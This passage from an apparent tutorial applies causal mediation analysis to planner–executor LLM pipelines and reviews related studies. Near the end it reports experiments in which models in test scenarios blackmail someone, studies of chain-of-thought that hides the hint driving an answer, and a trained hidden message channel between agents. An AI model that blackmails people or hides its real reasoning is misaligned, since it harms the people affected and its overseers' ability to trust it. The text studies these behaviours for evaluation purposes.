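Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser also define natural effects as ratios, which multiply to give the total effect. In the example, the pure direct effect multiplies the rate by 2.33 and the total indirect effect multiplies it by 3, so together they multiply it by 7. The pure indirect effect multiplies the rate by 4.1, so it is larger than the total indirect effect as a ratio but smaller in percentage points.

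### Controlled direct effects

A controlled direct effect is the effect of the executor's header when we fix the message to the same text on every ticket. With "check first" it is $0.15 - 0.05 = 0.10$, and with "run now" it is $0.75 - 0.45 = 0.30$. Pearl showed in 2001 that, in simple models like this one, the natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled ones. For the pure direct effect, the weights are each message's share of routine tickets, which gives $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.12$. For the total direct effect, the weights are the shares of urgent tickets, which gives $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.26$.

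The natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with another drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. To measure the natural direct effect, we keep aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. If we instead give the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the controlled direct effect is not zero.

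Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, point out that there are as many controlled direct effects as the mediator has values, but only two natural ones. For agents that write free text, the number of controlled effects is practically unlimited, and most of them concern messages that nobody would send. There are no controlled indirect effects, because no message stops the executor from reading the header itself. But since the planner and executor have separate headers, we can hold the executor's at "routine" and change only the planner's, which gives the pure indirect effect of 28 points.

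VanderWeele combined the controlled effect with the interaction in a four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out. With "check first" as the reference message, the 54 points break down like this:

- 10 points are the controlled direct effect, which involves neither mediation nor interaction.
- 2 points are interaction without mediation. The planner writes "run now" on 10% of routine tickets anyway, and on those the executor's header has 20 points more effect.
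- 14 points are the interaction calculated above, which requires the messages to change.
- 28 points are the pure indirect effect, which is mediation without interaction.

With "run now" as the reference message, the first two parts become 30 and −18. They still add up to the pure direct effect of 12, and the other two parts stay the same. So an evaluator who reports the first two parts also has to report the reference message.

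### Choosing an effect

The effects answer different practical questions, mostly about which agent should know that a ticket is urgent:

| Effect | Points | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 54 | How much does urgency raise the rate of unchecked restores? |
| Pure direct | 12 | How much would it raise the rate if the planner always read "routine"? |
| Total indirect | 42 | How much of the increase would hiding urgency from the planner remove? |
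| Pure indirect | 28 | How much would urgency raise the rate if the executor always read "routine"? |
| Total direct | 26 | How much of the increase would hiding urgency from the executor remove? |
| Controlled direct, "check first" | 10 | How much would urgency raise the rate if every message were "check first"? |
| Controlled direct, "run now" | 30 | How much would urgency raise the rate if every message were "run now"? |

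If the company can hide urgency from only one agent and wants fewer unchecked restores, it should choose the planner. The rate on urgent tickets would fall from 63% to 21%, compared with 37% if it hid urgency from the executor.

Pearl's 2001 paper has a similar pair of examples about a firm and its competitor. If the firm conceals a decision, the competitor doesn't react, and the decision has only its natural direct effect. If the firm bluffs the competitor into believing it has made a decision, the only effect comes from the competitor's reaction, and this is the natural indirect effect.

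In 2014, Pearl described the two indirect effects as two ways a response can depend on mediation. The 42 points are *owed* to mediation, because they would disappear if the planner's messages stopped changing with urgency. The 28 points are *explained* by mediation, because the messages would produce them even if the executor's header never changed. With no interaction, the two effects would be equal.

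According to Pearl's 2014 account, controlled effects suit policies that set a variable to a chosen value, such as a filter that replaces every message with "check first", while natural effects suit policies that strengthen or weaken a process, such as the planner's reaction to urgency. This distinction is more useful than the one Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser make, citing Pearl, when they recommend controlled effects for making policy and natural effects for understanding mechanisms. Hiding a header is also a policy, and its results are natural effects.

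The filter would reduce the effect of urgency from 54 points to 10. Robins and Greenland showed that a trial can estimate this kind of reduction by randomising both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the intermediate variable. They also showed that such a trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects when the exposure and the intermediate variable interact. According to Pearl, this second result led researchers to neglect natural effects for nine years.

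Someone who wants to know whether messages mediate anything still has to choose between the two splits. In their earlier paper, Nguyen and colleagues recommend the pure direct and total indirect effects, since without mediation the pure direct effect would equal the total effect. This split detects mediation in the executor that needs both an urgent header and a "run now" message, where the pure indirect effect is zero. But it misses mediation in the executor that needs only one of the two, where the total indirect effect is zero even though the message alone could produce the whole response. All four natural effects come from the same four averages, so it makes sense to report both splits.

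### Averages over different tasks

Each of these effects is an average, so it can hide large differences between cases. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with eight invented students and a college preparation course. The course may improve the students' readiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, partly by making them more self-aware. Its direct effect, which excludes the part through self-awareness, averages 0.5 points. For individual students it ranges from −2 to +3, and three of the eight would be worse off.

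With agents, differences between tasks can make the average indirect effect exactly zero. Suppose half the company's tickets follow the probabilities above, and the other half concern payroll databases, for which the planner takes urgency as a sign that something has already gone wrong. It writes "run now" on 80% of routine payroll tickets and only 10% of urgent ones. The executor responds to headers and messages as before. In percentage points, the effects are:

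| | Other tickets | Payroll tickets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 54 | −16 | 19 |
| Pure direct effect | 12 | 26 | 19 |
| Total indirect effect | 42 | −42 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 28 | −28 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | 26 | 12 | 19 |

Urgency changes the planner's messages on both kinds of ticket, and the messages strongly affect what the executor does. They make urgent payroll restores safer and other urgent restores riskier. These effects cancel in the averages, so the whole effect of urgency appears to be direct, and an evaluator might wrongly dismiss the messages. Comparing the two splits wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they agree. Neither would checking how often the planner writes "run now", which is 45% of tickets under either header.

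The average also depends on the mix of tickets. If payroll databases made up three quarters of the tickets, the average pure indirect effect would be −14 points, even though neither agent had changed. Calculating the effects separately for each kind of database would solve both problems here, if the logs record which kind each ticket is about.

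## When can these effects be identified?

We could learn from the hosting company's logs how often the planner writes each message and how the executor responds, but only for tickets on which both agents read the same header. The mixed cases, $Y(1, M(0))$ and $Y(0, M(1))$, would never appear. An effect is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, we could calculate it from the kind of data we can collect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest imagining infinite data, which separates whether an effect is identifiable from how precisely we can estimate it with a finite sample.

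### The assumptions

*Consistency* links potential outcomes to the recorded data. It requires that a "run now" inserted by the harness has the same effect as one sent by the planner. This fails if the insertion also changes a timestamp, the sender's name or the position of the text in the executor's input. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) points out that, in studies of people, meeting this requirement often means keeping the subjects unaware of the manipulation. Consistency also requires that tickets don't affect each other, which would fail if an executor became more careful after an earlier restore went wrong.

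*Positivity* means that the data contain the combinations we need. To calculate $E[Y(1, M(0))]$ from logs, every message that the planner writes on routine tickets must sometimes appear on urgent tickets of the same kind. This condition is easy to meet with two possible messages. In free text, hardly any message occurs twice, so an analyst has to group messages by meaning and assume that the wording within a group makes no difference.

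There must also be no unmeasured confounding, which covers three relationships:

- Header and message: nothing missing from the record $C$ of the task affects both the header and what the planner writes.
- Header and action: nothing missing from $C$ affects both the header and what the executor does.
- Message and action: among tickets with the same header and the same $C$, nothing else affects both the message and the action.

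Setting the header at random ensures that the first two conditions hold, but the third would still fail if the logs omitted the contents of the shared status file.

The last assumption is *cross-world independence*:

$$Y(x, m) \perp M(x') \mid C \quad \text{for } x \neq x'.$$

Among tickets with the same $C$, the message the planner would write under one header must be statistically independent of how the executor would respond to a given message under the other header. Nobody can check this in the logs, because a ticket has only one header at a time.

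### The mediation formula

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, derive the formula in three steps. For a task $c$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y(x,M(x'))=1 \mid c) &= \sum_m P(Y(x,m)=1,\; M(x')=m \mid c)\\
&= \sum_m P(Y(x,m)=1 \mid c)\,P(M(x')=m \mid c)\\
&= \sum_m P(Y=1 \mid x,m,c)\,P(m \mid x',c).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line goes through the possible messages one at a time. The middle line uses cross-world independence to split each joint probability into a product. The bottom line uses the other assumptions to replace potential outcomes with frequencies from the logs. Averaging over tasks gives the *mediation formula*:

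$$E[Y(x,M(x'))]=\sum_c P(c)\sum_m E[Y \mid x,m,c]\,P(m \mid x',c).$$

This is the earlier calculation, $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.21$, which combines the executor's responses under an urgent header with the planner's messages under a routine one.

### Why cross-world independence is disputed

Pearl derived the formula from a model in which each variable depends on its direct causes and its own error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. Cross-world independence follows because $M(x')$ varies only with the planner's error term and $Y(x, m)$ only with the executor's. Robins's rival model assumes independence only between potential outcomes that can occur together. Under that model, the hosting company's data would narrow the 21% figure only to a range of 5% to 25%.

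The argument for the weaker model is that experiments can test it. A trial that randomises both the treatment and the mediator would reveal ordinary confounding, because its outcomes would differ from those of people whose mediator took the same value naturally. But as Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, no such trial can include a treated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. To learn that value we would have to leave the patient untreated, and we usually cannot then return them to their original state and treat them. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), critics object to the stronger model's extra assumption mainly because even an experiment cannot verify it.

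*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives an example of how this assumption could fail unnoticed. The example asks whether knee replacement improves older people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. Suppose a gene damages natural knees and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the gene slows people down but causes no scars. With surgery, it cannot affect the artificial knee, but the scars lower quality of life. The gene therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group. Yet the people who would have walked slowly without surgery are the ones whom surgery would scar, which violates the assumption. No gene is known to have all these properties, but the example is plausible enough to show that checking for ordinary confounders cannot establish that the assumption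 holds.

The hosting company could have a similar problem. Suppose half its customers have had a failed restore, and the logs don't record which ones. The planner looks up this history only on urgent tickets, and the executor looks it up only on routine ones.

| | Clean history | Earlier failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner writes "run now" on urgent tickets | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Executor skips check: routine header, "check first" | 10% | 0% | 5% |
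| Executor skips check: routine header, "run now" | 90% | 0% | 45% |

The averages and everything else in the logs are the same as before, and an experiment that randomized the header and the message would not reveal a problem either. The mediation formula still gives a skip rate of 37% when the executor reads "routine" and the planner reads "urgent". But every customer with a clean history then gets "run now", which makes the executor skip the check 90% of the time, and the other customers always get a check. The correct rate is therefore 45%, and the pure indirect effect is 36 points instead of 28.

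Imai and colleagues considered running two experiments side by side, one that randomises only the treatment and one that also randomises the mediator. Even together, these identify the indirect effect only under a further assumption, such as that the treatment and the mediator do not interact in any individual. In their hypothetical population, the indirect effect is 1 for everybody, but the two experiments give an estimate of 0 because the interactions cancel on average.

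In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) studied whether a political candidate's race affects votes by changing which party voters assume the candidate belongs to. One group of respondents guessed the party of hypothetical candidates, and another chose between candidates after learning both race and party. The results suggest that race affected votes largely through the assumed party, while political experience had a mostly direct effect. But the guesses and the votes came from different people, so combining them required the standard mediation assumptions. An evaluator who tests a planner on one set of tickets and an executor on another needs the same assumptions to combine the results.

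### What changes when a pipeline can be rerun

Andrews and Didelez note that Robins and Greenland named an experiment that would identify these effects, a crossover trial without carry-over. In a version described by Imai and colleagues, the experimenter records a person's mediator and outcome under one treatment, then gives the same person the other treatment while holding the mediator at its recorded value. The first treatment must not affect the later outcome. This is hard to ensure with people, because the first treatment may give them a point of comparison for the second.

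An agent can start again from a stored input. For the hosting company, the procedure would be:

1. Give the planner a ticket with header $x'$ and record its message.
2. Restore everything the executor can read to the state it would be in under header $x$.
3. Give the executor the same ticket with header $x$ and the recorded message, using fresh sampling noise.
4. Record the action, repeat the procedure and average over tickets.

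In the example with unrecorded histories, this gives 45%, even if the evaluator doesn't know that histories matter. Both agents work on the same ticket, so its contents affect each of them as they normally would. Once the whole ticket is fixed, only the sampling noise varies. The software draws that noise separately for each agent, so cross-world independence given the ticket follows from how the software works. The mediation formula gave the wrong answer because the logs described the tickets too coarsely.

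Nabi and Benkeser show that natural effects can be identified without cross-world assumptions if a suitable characteristic, fixed before treatment, reveals what the mediator would be under the reference treatment. In their vaccine example, this characteristic would determine whether a person would catch the disease if unvaccinated. They don't expect such markers to exist in most applications. However, we can find out what a planner would write on a routine ticket by giving it one.

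The argument assumes that the two agents' noise is also independent in normal operation. For instance, if the production system gave both model calls the same random seed, the agents' choices might be correlated, and fresh noise in the experiment would remove a correlation that exists in production.

### Separable effects

Splitting the header also lets us describe these effects without mentioning two worlds. Robins and colleagues develop this idea from an example in the style of Pearl's. Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, partly through high blood pressure. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still be exposed to the other toxins. Their heart attack rate would be $E[Y(1, M(0))]$, and a trial of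 nicotine-free cigarettes could measure it directly.

*Separable effects* are the effects of setting parts of a treatment separately. Here the parts are $x_S$, the planner's copy of the header, and $x_R$, the executor's copy. Running all four combinations measures the separable effects without any assumption about confounding between message and action. To interpret them as natural direct and indirect effects, we need $x_S$ to affect the action only through the message, and $x_R$ to have no effect on the message. The condition on $x_R$ holds in this pipeline because the planner finishes writing before the executor reads anything, but the condition on $x_S$ can easily fail.

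Medical treatments can seldom be divided into separate parts like this. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025), which tries to separate the effects of surgery and anaesthesia on children's development, notes that it is difficult to think of real exposures that divide neatly. Even when a division makes sense, an ordinary trial gives each patient either all the parts or none. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) explains that data from such a trial cannot verify the conditions for separating the parts' effects, although a future trial that set the parts independently could in principle test them. In a pipeline that the company controls, this future trial would mean giving the two agents different text.

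Robins and colleagues also mention a six-arm trial, which adds the two original treatments to the four combinations. For the hosting company, the two extra arms would be the untouched system handling routine tickets and the untouched system handling urgent ones. If the executor behaved differently when the harness set both copies to "urgent" than on an ordinary urgent ticket, either the splitting itself changes behaviour or urgency also reaches the agents another way, such as through the ticket's place in a queue.

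An experimenter can set a header without fully controlling what the executor takes from it. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* considers a treatment whose direct effect runs through an unobserved intermediate state. If that state depends on the treatment but not on the mediator, the usual formula gives a lower bound on the size of the state's effect. For example, if the executor registers urgency on 80% of urgent headers and on no routine ones, a direct effect of 12 points from the header would mean that registering urgency has an effect of $12/0.8 = 15$ points.

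### Side channels and changes to the environment

Rerunning works only if the evaluator can restore everything the executor reads. Suppose again that the planner notes urgent tickets in a shared incident log, and that an executor who finds such a note treats the ticket as urgent whatever its own header shows. When the planner's header is urgent and the executor's is routine, the rate of unchecked restores is 63%, compared with 37% without the log. Changing only the planner's header from routine to urgent raises the rate by 54 points. An evaluator who took this for the pure indirect effect would attribute to the message 26 points that came through the log.

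The six-arm comparison would not reveal the mistake, because the log works the same way in the untouched system. Restoring the log to its routine state before the executor starts would bring the rate back to 37%, but only an evaluator who knows about the log would think to do this. It helps if all communication must cross a single boundary, like the one where Zhang and Emu intervene in their study of internal representations.

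The problem is harder when something the planner does affects both its message and what the executor sees. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this a treatment-induced confounder. Suppose a different planner tries to make a safety copy of the database before anything overwrites it. Because it prioritises urgent tickets, it succeeds on 80% of them but only 10% of routine ones. It writes "run now" exactly when the copy exists. The executor skips the check only if it can see a copy *and* the message is "run now", so it skips the check on 80% of urgent tickets and 10% of routine ones.

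If the executor on an urgent ticket received the message from a routine one, and nothing else changed, it would skip the check only if the planner could copy the database under both headers. If every database the planner can copy on a routine ticket can also be copied on an urgent one, the executor would skip the check 10% of the time. If success under one header is unrelated to success under the other, the figure is 8%. If the planner can copy a database under the routine header only when it would fail under the urgent one, the figure is zero. The logs would be identical in all three cases, even though they record whether a copy exists. Andrews and Didelez explain that recording the confounder is not enough in general, because its values under the two treatments depend on the same background factors and the data don't show how those values are related.

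Here, splitting the header correctly measures a different effect, the planner's whole influence, including the safety copy. A planner that reads "routine" makes a copy only 10% of the time, so the executor skips the check on 10% of tickets whatever its own header shows. The direct effect is then zero, and the planner's header accounts for the whole effect. Robins and colleagues prove that an ordinary two-arm trial can identify separable effects of this kind if only one part of the treatment affects the confounder, but not if both parts do.

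To isolate the message, the harness needs two copies of the environment. It runs the planner with a routine header in one and an urgent header in the other, then delivers the routine run's message to an executor in the urgent run's environment. Both runs use the same database, so the result reflects which databases the planner can copy under each header. Copying the environment is feasible for files and test databases, but usually not for a payment or an email to a customer. Mahale (2026) notes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that Shah's method replays agents with mocked tools and leaves real tools, with their side effects, out of scope. In a longer exchange, any earlier action may become a confounder of this kind.

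### Contradictory messages

The harness can also produce combinations of message and header that never occur naturally. Suppose half of the planner's "run now" messages on urgent tickets mention that the customer marked the request urgent. An executor with a routine header that receives one of these messages notices the contradiction and always checks. When the executor has a routine header and receives the planner's messages for urgent tickets, it now skips the check on only $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 19\%$ of tickets. The pure indirect effect falls from 28 points to 10, although the messages have as much influence as before when the planner's and executor's headers match. The total indirect effect is still 42 points, because the executor's header is urgent throughout that comparison and the planner's routine messages don't mention urgency.

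The 10 points correctly measure the effect of urgent messages on an executor that believes the ticket is routine. This effect matters to the company if it is considering hiding urgency from the executor, but it poorly describes how messages influence the executor on ordinary tickets.

Mahale proposes reporting the probability that a model would have taken the action the experimenter forces on it. In a simulated chain of steps, a later step copied an earlier one with probability 0.9. Measuring the earlier step's direct effect meant changing it while holding the later step at its original action. When the earlier step was changed, the later step would have taken its original action only about 10% of the time, or 1% with a copying probability of 0.99. The average over changed and unchanged runs was about 48% in both cases, which hides the problem, so Mahale recommends reporting the two kinds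 of run separately.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, estimated natural indirect effects in a working retail customer service pipeline made up of a query rewriter, a planner, a router that picks the tool, and a response generator. For each module, they replaced the outputs of the modules before it with better ones from a stronger model, then either let the module respond or froze its original output. Averaged over 500 tasks, letting the router respond lowered their failure index by 1.01. For comparison, the index differed by 2.81 between tasks where the agent chose the right first action and tasks where it did not.

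The router had written its frozen output for a worse plan, so some of this difference may come from the mismatch between that output and the new plan. Yoon and Kim suspect that later modules adapt to the usual outputs of earlier ones, including their errors. Their evidence is a trend across three models, which is suggestive at most. If they are right, an unfamiliar combination could disrupt a pipeline even when each of its parts is an improvement.

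### Hidden shared state

If memory persists between runs, an earlier run can affect a later one, as in a crossover trial with carry-over effects. An executor that stores a summary of every ticket may recall its earlier decision when it sees the same ticket again. A cache that returns an old answer to a similar request could make changing the header appear to have no effect.

Imai and colleagues suggest a partial test for carry-over. In the second period, the experimenter does not manipulate the mediator for some subjects, and compares their outcomes with those of people who received the same treatment in the first period. For agents, we can rerun some tickets, changing only the sampling noise. If the executor skips the check more or less often than in the original runs, by more than chance would explain, something has carried over. To test whether the insertion itself matters, we can also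 have the harness deliver the planner's own message back to the executor. Neither test would detect a hidden state that affected the original runs and the reruns equally.

Some hidden state is controlled by the company that serves the model. For example, the way it batches requests makes a hosted model's outputs vary even at temperature 0. Mahale argues that this limits exact replay even when the random seed is controlled. The variation mostly adds noise, and would bias the comparison only if the batches differed systematically between conditions, for example because the evaluator ran all the routine cases at night.

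### Interventional effects

When natural effects are out of reach, researchers often estimate *interventional effects* instead. These replace the planner's own message with one drawn at random from the messages it writes under header $x'$ on tickets with the same recorded features. They need no cross-world assumption, and logs can identify them even when there is a treatment-induced confounder $L$, provided that the logs record it. The formula given by Zhou and Wodtke is, in the notation used here,

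$$\sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{l,m} E[Y \mid x,l,m,c]\;P(l \mid x,c)\;P(m \mid x',c).$$

In the example with the safety copy, the executor on an urgent ticket finds a copy 80% of the time and receives a randomly drawn routine message, which is "run now" 10% of the time. It therefore skips the check on 8% of tickets. The same calculation gives 64% for urgent tickets with urgent messages and 1% for routine tickets with routine messages. The interventional direct effect is then $8 - 1 = 7$ points, and the indirect effect is $64 - 8 = 56$ points.

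These add up to 63 points, but the total effect of urgency is 70. The two figures differ because a random message no longer matches the database. In normal operation, "run now" always comes with a safety copy, but a random "run now" often arrives without one. Zhou and Wodtke call the sum the *overall effect* to distinguish it from the total effect, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that interventional effects were not designed to split the total.

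A more serious drawback is that an interventional indirect effect can be positive even when the message mediates nothing. Miles showed that, without stronger assumptions, these effects fail the sharp null criterion. In the earlier example with test and live databases, no ticket has an effect through its own message. But if the logs don't record the type of database, a random draw gives some live databases messages that the planner wrote for test databases. The executor follows those messages, which produces an interventional indirect effect of 25 points.

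Nguyen and colleagues trace the difference to how researchers define the two effects. They define natural effects for an individual and interventional effects for a group that shares the same recorded features. With agents, the source of the replacement message determines which effect is measured. An evaluator who reruns the planner on the same ticket can measure a natural effect, while one who shuffles messages between similar tickets measures an interventional effect. Nabi and Benkeser object that doctors would hardly ever assign a mediator at random, so the interventional effect may not describe any realistic policy. A harness could easily deliver messages at random, but a company would seldom have a reason to do so outside an experiment.

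## Should one change the sender's input or the message?

To change what the executor reads, an evaluator can rerun the planner with a different header and deliver whatever it writes. The evaluator can also ignore the planner and put a chosen text in place of its message. For the restore of the larger database, these two interventions and a change of header for both agents give three different answers:

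| Intervention | Executor's header | Unchecked restores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the header for both agents | routine, then urgent | 9% to 63% | 54 points |
| Change only the planner's header | routine | 9% to 37% | 28 points |
| Force the message from "check first" to "run now" | routine | 5% to 45% | 40 points |

The 40 points are a *message effect*, the change in the outcome when one message replaces another and everything else the executor receives stays the same. With an urgent header, the message effect is 60 points.

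### From the message effect to the indirect effect

Forcing the message changes it on every ticket. Changing the planner's header raises the share of "run now" messages only from 10% to 80%, so the pure indirect effect is smaller:

$$0.28 = 0.40 \times (0.8 - 0.1).$$

Likewise, with the executor's header at "urgent", $0.60 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, which is the total indirect effect.

If the company installs a planner that writes "run now" on 30% of tickets regardless of the header, the message effect is still 40 points, but the indirect effect of urgency is $0.40 \times (0.3 - 0.3) = 0$. An evaluator who tested only the executor would not see that the indirect effect is zero.

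The two factors resemble what Lowe and colleagues call listening and signalling, but an agent can signal even if its messages don't depend on the input under study. For example, a planner that ignores urgency but writes "check first" for large databases is signalling. Its messages mediate the effect of the database's size but not the effect of urgency.

With free text there are many possible messages, and the product becomes a sum:

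$$\mathrm{NIE} = \sum_m E[Y(0,m)]\,\big[P(M(1)=m) - P(M(0)=m)\big].$$

A message contributes to this sum only if urgency changes how often the planner writes it. Suppose an evaluator types "the backup check has already passed", and the executor then skips the check 95% of the time, 90 percentage points more than after "check first". If the planner never writes this sentence, it adds nothing to the indirect effect. The indirect effect is at most the gap between the effects of the planner's most and least persuasive messages, multiplied by the share of its messages that urgency shifts.

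Both formulas apply to a single task. Over many tasks, the average indirect effect is the product of the two factors' averages plus their covariance. In the earlier example with test and live databases, the covariance is −25 points, which cancels the apparent effect of 25 points. We therefore need to measure both factors on the same tickets.

### Natural messages and precise edits

When we rerun the planner with an urgent header, we get messages that it would write for an urgent ticket. But the header may change several things about them. The planner might recommend running the restore, leave out the age of the backup, mention a deadline and write less overall. The 28 points include the effects of all these changes, so we can't tell which moved the executor. The header can also affect the executor through a side channel, as it did through the shared incident log, which added 26 points.

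Leaks are easier to rule out when only the sender has access to the information that changes. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, built pairs of lookup problems that differed only in a fact known to the sender. The receiver's context was the same in both versions, and it received only a message of four vectors from the sender. When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. Since the receiver's own context never changed, the whole effect was indirect. The researchers had trained the channel to distinguish such facts, so these figures show what it can carry but are little evidence about agents that exchange ordinary text.

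Editing the message avoids leaks from the planner's input, because the planner has already finished and its input doesn't change. An edit can be as small as one word, and the evaluator doesn't need to rerun the planner. Zhu's tests on executors similarly start every condition from the same frozen upstream output. But the edited text may be something the planner would never write. The executor may then react to an odd phrase or a contradiction, and the result will depend on how well the evaluator imitates the planner.

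A compromise is to rerun the planner on the same ticket, with the same header, until it makes the other recommendation. This planner writes "run now" on 10% of routine tickets, so it would take ten attempts on average. It would take about a thousand if the planner did so only once in a thousand runs. This gives us a natural message with the recommendation we want, although it may still differ from a "run now" written for an urgent ticket.

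### Written reasoning as the mediator

Researchers faced the same choice when studying single models. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the answer may or may not depend on those steps. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) treated the written reasoning as a mediator between the problem and the answer.

They asked GPT-4 to alter each problem, discarded poor alterations by hand, and collected reasoning for both versions. For example, one question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version asked about Neptune. For the indirect effect, a model answered the Vulcan question after reading the reasoning about Neptune. For the direct effect, it answered the Neptune question after reading the reasoning about Vulcan. Both effects are falls in accuracy from the original question with its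 own reasoning, so they correspond to the two pure effects. In percentage points, the results for models reading their own reasoning were:

| | Indirect, ChatGPT | Direct, ChatGPT | Indirect, GPT-4 | Direct, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

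On the maths problems, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning, while GPT-4's depended more on the problem. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often judged the substituted reasoning to be wrong and went on to write correct steps. A low indirect effect can therefore come from a model that checks what it reads. Because GPT-4 added these steps before answering, the researchers had not fully fixed the mediator. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that adopts the conclusion of the substituted reasoning from one that is merely confused by the mismatch, since accuracy falls in both cases.

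In further tests, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and other models answered. Paul and colleagues call the results controlled effects, but GPT-4 and the answering model are effectively a sender and a receiver, so the indirect effects are close to natural indirect effects in a two-agent pipeline. On maths, the indirect effects ranged from 1.4 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 62.6 for GPT-3.5-Instruct. ChatGPT's was 57.8 points, about the same as with its own reasoning. On the yes-or-no questions, however, it was only 2.6 points, compared with 15.3 with its own reasoning, so who wrote the text may matter on some tasks. All these models are several generations old.

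Later studies of reasoning used hints to change the input. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) told models, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Earlier researchers had called reasoning unfaithful if such a hint changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava put such reasoning into a prompt without the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect of the professor's opinion was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. With a hint that gave away the answer in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

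So a message may carry the effect of urgency without mentioning urgency, and searching the planner's messages for the word would not show whether they carry that effect. But the language model that checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how a hint's influence builds up over a model's reasoning. They took reasoning a model had written after a hint, put its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so editing any one sentence would have missed most of the effect. However, for each of their 40 questions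 they chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so their results describe cases where the hint worked and would overstate the average indirect effect.

The same study tested whether unnatural edits give misleading results. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into its reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero, as did sentences from other models and from the same model in other contexts. The researchers then resampled the model's own reasoning at that point and kept sentences with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

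Resampled sentences may also have fit the details of the case better, so familiar wording may not explain the whole difference. The messages an executor receives come from another agent, so unfamiliar wording may be less out of place in them than in the executor's own reasoning. Still, if a handwritten message doesn't change the executor's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the planner's own messages wouldn't.

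Intervening inside a model doesn't by itself show whether an effect passes through text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined internal features that models used both when they reasoned in writing and when they answered immediately. The features affected the answer about equally either way. A feature can therefore affect the answer when a model reasons in writing, even if that effect doesn't depend on what the model writes.

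### When a message overrides evidence

With separate agents, the receiver may have enough evidence to answer correctly by itself. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such a receiver also reads another agent's draft. It used 750 items from five benchmarks, covering database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require combining facts from several passages. The main sender was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and five models served as receivers.

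The researchers gave each receiver the evidence or withheld it, and showed it the message or put a neutral placeholder in its place. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy as a receiver was:

| | Message hidden | Message shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 33.1% | 67.4% |
| With evidence | 72.9% | 67.2% |

The message raised accuracy by 34 points without the evidence and lowered it by almost 6 with the evidence. The evidence raised accuracy by 40 points when the message was hidden but did not raise it when the message was shown. The evidence made the message less helpful in all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, which is unsurprising because a receiver that already has the facts needs the message less. But an ideal receiver would ignore a harmful message, so the loss of almost 6 points shows that receivers failed to use the evidence.

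Across the combinations, the average value of the message to a receiver with evidence was −0.6 points (confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3). This average combines large effects in both directions. An item counted as solvable if the receiver answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. Messages led receivers to a wrong answer on 297 of 2,667 solvable items, or 11%. The worst rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries. Messages also led receivers to the right answer on many items they got wrong alone, including 29 of 53 for GPT-4o mini on one benchmark.

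To see whether the receivers were copying, Gong and colleagues examined 82 overrides and found that the receiver's answer matched the sender's specific wrong answer in 77 of them (94%). The 82 were all the overrides in the five combinations of receiver and benchmark with the highest override rates. None of these combinations involved database queries, and one of the receivers, GPT-5.4, was not among the five receivers in the main experiment. The 94% figure therefore applies to question answering and may not hold for all 297 overrides.

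#### Reversing the conclusion

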